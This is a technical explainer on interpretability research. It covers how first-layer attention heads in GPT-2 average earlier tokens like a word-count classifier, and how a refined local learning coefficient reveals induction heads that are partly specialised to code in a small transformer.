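A head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In the first layer, the score for position $i$ depends only on the current token, the token $x_i$ at that position, and the position itself. The model adds the vectors for token and position and then rescales the sum, so their effects don't separate exactly. Gibson found an approximation in which they do. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weight on position $i$ becomes

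$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,u(x_i)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_j p_j\,u(x_j).$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attention that position $i$ would receive if all tokens were identical, and $u(t)$ measures how strongly the head favours token $t$. On 100 web texts, the approximation typically placed about 5 percent of a head's attention on the wrong positions.

Some heads in the layer attend mostly to nearby positions, and some spread their attention about equally over the whole text. In a third group, the attention weight $p_i$ falls slowly with distance, so these heads draw on a wide stretch of text. Gibson studied six heads from this third group.

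The denominator $D$ is an obstacle to a simple description, since it depends on every token in the text. But it is also an average, and averages over many tokens tend to be stable. If the earlier tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of $D$ would be

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \operatorname{Var}(u)\sum_{j<n} p_j^2,$$

where $n$ is the current position. A head that spreads its attention equally over 500 tokens has $\sum p_j^2 = 0.002$, so the standard deviation of $D$ is only 4.5 percent of that of $u$. For a head that attends equally to 5 tokens, it is 45 percent.

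Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson also measured $D$ directly, always with "the" as the current token. $D$ was moderately stable within any one text. It also stayed near a common value across 1,000 web texts, though less closely for three of the six heads. Those three emphasise stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and texts differ in how many they contain.

### The sum that reaches a neuron

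If $D$ is almost constant, its value can come from a single calibration text. Gibson chose one with an average density of stop words. The six heads also have similar positional weights, so one typical set of $p_i$ can stand in for all of them. Their combined contribution to the input of neuron $j$ is then approximately

$$C_j = \sum_i p_i\,c_j(x_i), \qquad c_j(t) = \sum_{h} \frac{u_h(t)}{D_h}\cdot\frac{o_h(t)\cdot w_j}{s}.$$

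The vector $o_h(t)$ is head $h$'s output when it attends to token $t$, and $w_j$ is neuron $j$'s input direction. The model divides the residual stream by the scale $s$ before the feed-forward block. Every token in the vocabulary therefore has a fixed contribution $c_j(t)$ to each neuron, and the six heads together compute a weighted average of these contributions over the tokens in the text.

To find neurons that depend on context, Gibson computed these contributions for the whole vocabulary. A neuron qualified if at least 20 of its contributions were above 5.0 in absolute value.

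One of these neurons, which Gibson numbers 704 in one place and 300 in another, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "favour", "colour", "whilst", "London" and "NHS", and its most negative ones from "color", "center", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". It was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it from its activations there.

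A small example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Suppose five tokens precede "the", and the more recent ones have somewhat larger weights:

| Weight $p_i$ | British version | Contribution | American version | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | whilst | +5 | while | 0 |
| 0.15 | the | 0 | the | 0 |
| 0.20 | colour | +8 | color | −7 |
| 0.25 | of | 0 | of | 0 |
| 0.30 | armour | +4 | armor | −4 |

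The British version adds $0.5 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 3.3$ to the neuron's input, while the American version adds $-1.4 - 1.2 = -2.6$. Swapping "colour" and "armour" raises the British total only to 3.7. In GPT-2 the weights cover hundreds of tokens and differ less between neighbouring tokens, so word order matters even less.

### Why this is close to counting words

We can rewrite the sum over the vocabulary as $C_j = \sum_t f(t)\,c_j(t)$, where $f(t)$ is the share of positional weight that falls on token $t$. If the weight did not decline with distance, $f(t)$ would be the token's frequency in the preceding text. Together, the heads and the neuron's input weights work like a linear classifier on token frequencies.

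Gibson compares this to naive Bayes classification, an old method for sorting documents that gives each word a score and adds up the scores. The score is the logarithm of how many times more common the word is in one class of text than in the other. A word 50 times as common in British as in American text would score $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. One difference is that naive Bayes predictions become more confident as a document gets longer, whereas the heads compute an average, which doesn't grow with length.

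The neuron's input is higher in British text than in American text even when the current token is "the" in both. This is a within-token effect rather than a composition effect, but it comes entirely from the mix of earlier tokens. A unit can therefore respond differently to the same token in code and in prose through a mechanism as simple as a running word count. Shuffling the earlier tokens would be a good test for this, since it should barely change the six heads' contribution.

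The Commonwealth neuron's input also depends on both spelling and subject. An American newspaper's report on the Labour Party in London would contain some tokens that raise the input and others that lower it. There is no clear answer to whether the neuron responds to a variety of English or to British topics, because its weights don't separate the two.

The circuit is only partly specialised. The same six heads average the preceding text for every neuron Gibson found, whatever its topic, and only the neuron's input weights select the tokens that matter for one text type. An untrained network may also do some of this averaging, but its random input weights would be unlikely to give British spellings a high contribution and their American counterparts a low one.

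### More neurons, and how far to trust the labels

Gibson had DeepSeek-R1, a language model, name each neuron's topic from the 50 tokens with the largest contributions. These are some of the results:

| Neuron | Label | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1498 | Programming and System Design | import, struct, config, Python, kernel |
| 2920 | Legal and Regulatory Language | shall, pursuant, herein, notwithstanding |
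| 966 | Narrative Descriptions | looked, slowly, walked, smiled |
| 734 | Media Reporting and Public Statements | told, spokesman, reporters, insisted |
| 1292 | Health and Nutrition | protein, cholesterol, income, rivers, apartments |

At least 14 of the labels contain the word "programming". Several others correspond to prose genres, for which other studies provide little evidence. The contributions of "pursuant" and "herein" fit legal drafting better than legal subject matter, because news reports about trials seldom use either word.

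Gibson argues that the method is less prone to the illusion found in BERT, because the contributions are properties of the model, not of a dataset. This is partly right, since the calculation covers every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that a sample of text might lack. But a label based on the top 50 tokens has much the same weakness as one based on the top ten passages. For example, neuron 1292 supposedly responds to health and nutrition, but its list also includes "income", "rivers" and "apartments".

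The lists also don't account for how often each token occurs. A rare token with a contribution of 8 will usually affect the neuron less than a common one with a contribution of 2. For some neurons, the top contributions came mostly from "glitch tokens", fragments that are not ordinary words. Multiplying each contribution by the token's frequency in code, and again in prose, would show which tokens make the neuron respond differently to the two.

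The published selection also looks tidier than the full set of neurons. Gibson told DeepSeek-R1 to leave out neurons with many glitch tokens or offensive content, and separately excluded neurons that reflected social stereotypes.

### Why code shifts the denominators

Programming texts have unusual values of $D$ in two of the heads that emphasise stop words, and a Java text is also an outlier in a third. Gibson attributes such outliers to unusual densities of stop words, and code contains few stop words.

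Suppose a head gives stop words $u = 3$ and all other tokens $u = 1$. If 45 percent of prose tokens and 10 percent of code tokens are stop words, then

$$D_{\text{prose}} = 0.45 \times 3 + 0.55 = 1.9, \qquad D_{\text{code}} = 0.10 \times 3 + 0.90 = 1.2.$$

Every token receives attention in proportion to $1/D$, so "import" gets 1.6 times as much in code as it would at the same position in prose. Using the prose value for both would underestimate this head's contribution on code by 37 percent. Gibson suggests calibrating on a programming text when studying code. The approximation also gave consistently low values on the Bible for a neuron that responds to religious texts, which Gibson again attributes to an abnormal density of stop words.

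The approximation closely tracked the true contribution of the six heads for the neurons selected as context-sensitive. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation was 0.95 and the median unexplained variance was 14 percent. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10 percent unexplained if the approximation had the right scale and no constant error, so part of the remaining error is probably systematic. Gibson does report a small bias in some neurons, with no known cause.

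These figures describe only part of a neuron's input. The other heads in the layer and the current token also contribute, and the total then passes through the nonlinearity. Gibson tested the approximation only with "the" as the current token. A neuron with a strong contribution from code tokens might stay inactive on many other current tokens, or respond to some of them in any text. Gibson also didn't remove any neurons, so we don't know whether GPT-2 needs them to predict code or British English.

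The account doesn't extend directly to the context neurons in Pythia. Pythia encodes position by rotating vectors inside each head, so a head's preference between two tokens can change with their distance, and attention no longer separates neatly into position and content. Gibson looked at Pythia briefly and could not rule out that some heads behave this way. Pythia's first-layer neurons depend only on the current token, so a neuron that counts earlier tokens could not appear before the second layer. Most of the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are in the middle layers, where heads have more than raw tokens to average.

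### Weights and circuits beyond the first layer

Liu and Deng used the model's weights and those of a sparse autoencoder to find which input tokens would activate each autoencoder feature and which next tokens the feature promotes. For the input side, they multiplied the vector that determines when the feature is active by the model's token embeddings. For the output side, they multiplied the vector the feature adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix. They counted a feature as semantic on the input or output side if its top tokens on that side formed a coherent group.

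In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers had a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share of features with a coherent group of output tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50 percent in the last. If features for code follow the same pattern, an early one may just respond to tokens such as "def", while a late one may promote tokens that often come next in code. Explaining most features in between would require tracing their connections to other parts of the model. In two Gemma models, however, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, both shares were high at the two ends of the network and lower in the middle.

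Tracing connections between neurons has recently become more practical. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues used gradients to estimate which feed-forward neurons influence a particular output. They report that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. For questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

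The same kind of tracing could help show whether a model uses specialised circuitry for a text type. A researcher could trace the prediction of a closing bracket in a Python file and in a newspaper article, then compare the two circuits. If they were nearly identical, the model would be using a general bracket mechanism in both. If the Python circuit also contained neurons that identify the text as code, those neurons would be candidates for a specialised part. Both examples would need the same kind of bracket at a similar distance from the opening one, or the circuits might differ for reasons unrelated to text type.

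### How sensitive the loss is to one head's weights

Researchers can also find out what a component contributes to a text type by disturbing its weights instead of its activations. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this throughout the training of a small transformer. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each, no feed-forward neurons and about 3 million parameters, and was trained on part of the Pile.

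The measure is based on how much the loss rises on a chosen dataset after small changes to one head's weights, with the rest of the model held fixed. The head needs little information to do its work on that dataset if many changes leave the loss almost unchanged, and more if most changes raise it.

Let $v^*$ be the head's trained weights and $\ell'(v)$ the average loss on the chosen dataset when the head has weights $v$. The refined local learning coefficient is defined by

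$$V(t) = \operatorname{vol}\{v \text{ near } v^* : |\ell'(v) - \ell'(v^*)| < t\}, \qquad \lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

$V(t)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings that keep the loss within $t$ of its trained value, and $\lambda$ measures how fast that volume shrinks as $t$ decreases. If halving $t$ always halves the volume, $\lambda$ is 1. For a single weight whose displacement $v$ raises the loss by $v^2$, the allowed range is $|v| < \sqrt t$. Halving $t$ shrinks this range by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$.

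By this definition, a weight that raises the loss by $100v^2$ also has a $\lambda$ of 1/2, so the exact coefficient ignores how steeply the loss rises. In practice, the volume is impossible to calculate for a real network. Wang and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by sampling random settings near the trained weights and computing

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell'(v)] - \ell'(v^*)\big),$$

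where the sampling favours settings with low loss and a small distance from $v^*$. They set $n\beta$ to 30, and the strength $\gamma$ of the preference for small distances to 200.

The estimate does depend on steepness. If the loss rises by $a v^2$ in a single weight, it works out at

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta\,a}{2n\beta\,a + \gamma},$$

which is 0.12 for $a = 1$ and 0.48 for $a = 100$. An estimate on code can therefore be higher than one on prose because more of the head's weights matter, because each matters more, or both.

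Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the model has reached a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. The true value is unknown for any real transformer, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers.

### Induction heads and code

Two heads in the second layer of the main model were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. A first-layer head that attends to the previous token adds information about "Mrs" at the position of "Dalloway", which allows the induction head to find that position and copy the name. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, so it suits code, where the names of variables and functions recur often.

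Most of the other heads were multigram heads, which store common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. For example, one helps predict "from" after "prevent". As Wang and colleagues predicted, heads that store sequences uncommon in code had lower coefficients on GitHub code than on the Pile, while the induction heads had higher ones. On code, disturbing the induction heads raised the loss considerably more than disturbing the second-layer multigram heads.

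This doesn't show that the induction heads form a circuit for code. Suppose an induction head is useful on 10 percent of tokens in prose and 30 percent in code, and that a given change to its weights raises the loss by the same amount each time the head is useful. The average loss then rises three times as steeply on code. In the one-weight example, the estimate goes from 0.12 for prose to 0.24 for code, although the head does the same job in both. This is another composition effect, but here the text types differ in how often there is an opportunity to copy, not in how often a particular token appears.

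The two induction heads, which Wang and colleagues label 1:6 and 1:7, had almost identical coefficients on the Pile at the end of training, but on GitHub code the coefficient for 1:6 was clearly higher. Code contains more repetition, but that cannot easily explain the difference by itself, because both heads had the same opportunities to copy.

To see how the heads differed, the researchers mean-ablated each one and looked at the tokens where the loss rose most. For head 1:6, more of these tokens were in repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. The researchers describe the head as partly specialised to code. It might equally be specialised to copying punctuation, which is more common in code but also occurs in reference lists and web addresses. The examples are those with the largest loss increases, so they may not be typical of what the head does.

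For comparison, the researchers calculated the trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The values for GitHub code were too noisy to interpret.

A code circuit and a general copying circuit would give different results in several experiments:

| Experiment | Circuit for code | General copying circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head and compare the damage at repeated names in code and in prose | damage mainly in code | similar damage in both |
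| Repeat a sequence of random tokens | little copying | copying works |
| Train the same model without code | the head does not form | the head still forms |

The first experiment should match the names for length, distance from their previous occurrence, and how well the model predicts them before the removal. An intermediate result is quite possible. A head could copy in any text but more readily after an opening bracket, which would make it partly general and partly adapted to code.

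Another head in the same model matched brackets and quotation marks. Of the 1,000 tokens most affected by its removal, 98 percent closed a pair opened earlier. Removing it also sharply raised the loss on artificial sentences with parentheses. The head also works in ordinary sentences, so anyone who studied it only on source files could easily mistake it for a code head.

### When the heads take on their roles

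Over about 50,000 training steps, the small model first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. Wang and colleagues also computed the coefficient for all of the model's weights together, on many kinds of text. For children's stories, Wikipedia, research abstracts in four fields and several human languages, the curve over training had nearly the same shape as for the Pile and differed mainly in height. For programming languages, however, the rise while the induction heads formed was much more prominent.

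At least in this model, the various kinds of prose seem to have relied on the same developments at about the same times. The mechanism that sets code apart also works on prose. The model has no feed-forward neurons, so the experiment can't show when context neurons form.

Induction head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before the other induction head, 1:6, which could explain the division between them. By the time 1:6 began to copy, 1:7 may already have been handling most repetitions of ordinary words, leaving punctuation and other patterns common in code as the main source of further improvement. Retraining the model with 1:7 disabled from the start would test this, since 1:6 should then become a general induction head if the explanation is right.

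A head's role may also change during training. After 8,500 steps, a first-layer head helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, it mainly supported the head that matches brackets. A first-layer head initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but a second-layer head later took over that role. A unit in a finished model may therefore respond to a different text type from the one that first shaped its weights.

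Training does not always divide code and prose between two induction heads. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting weights. Of the four models, two had a pair of induction heads. The other two had only one, which had to handle both code and prose.
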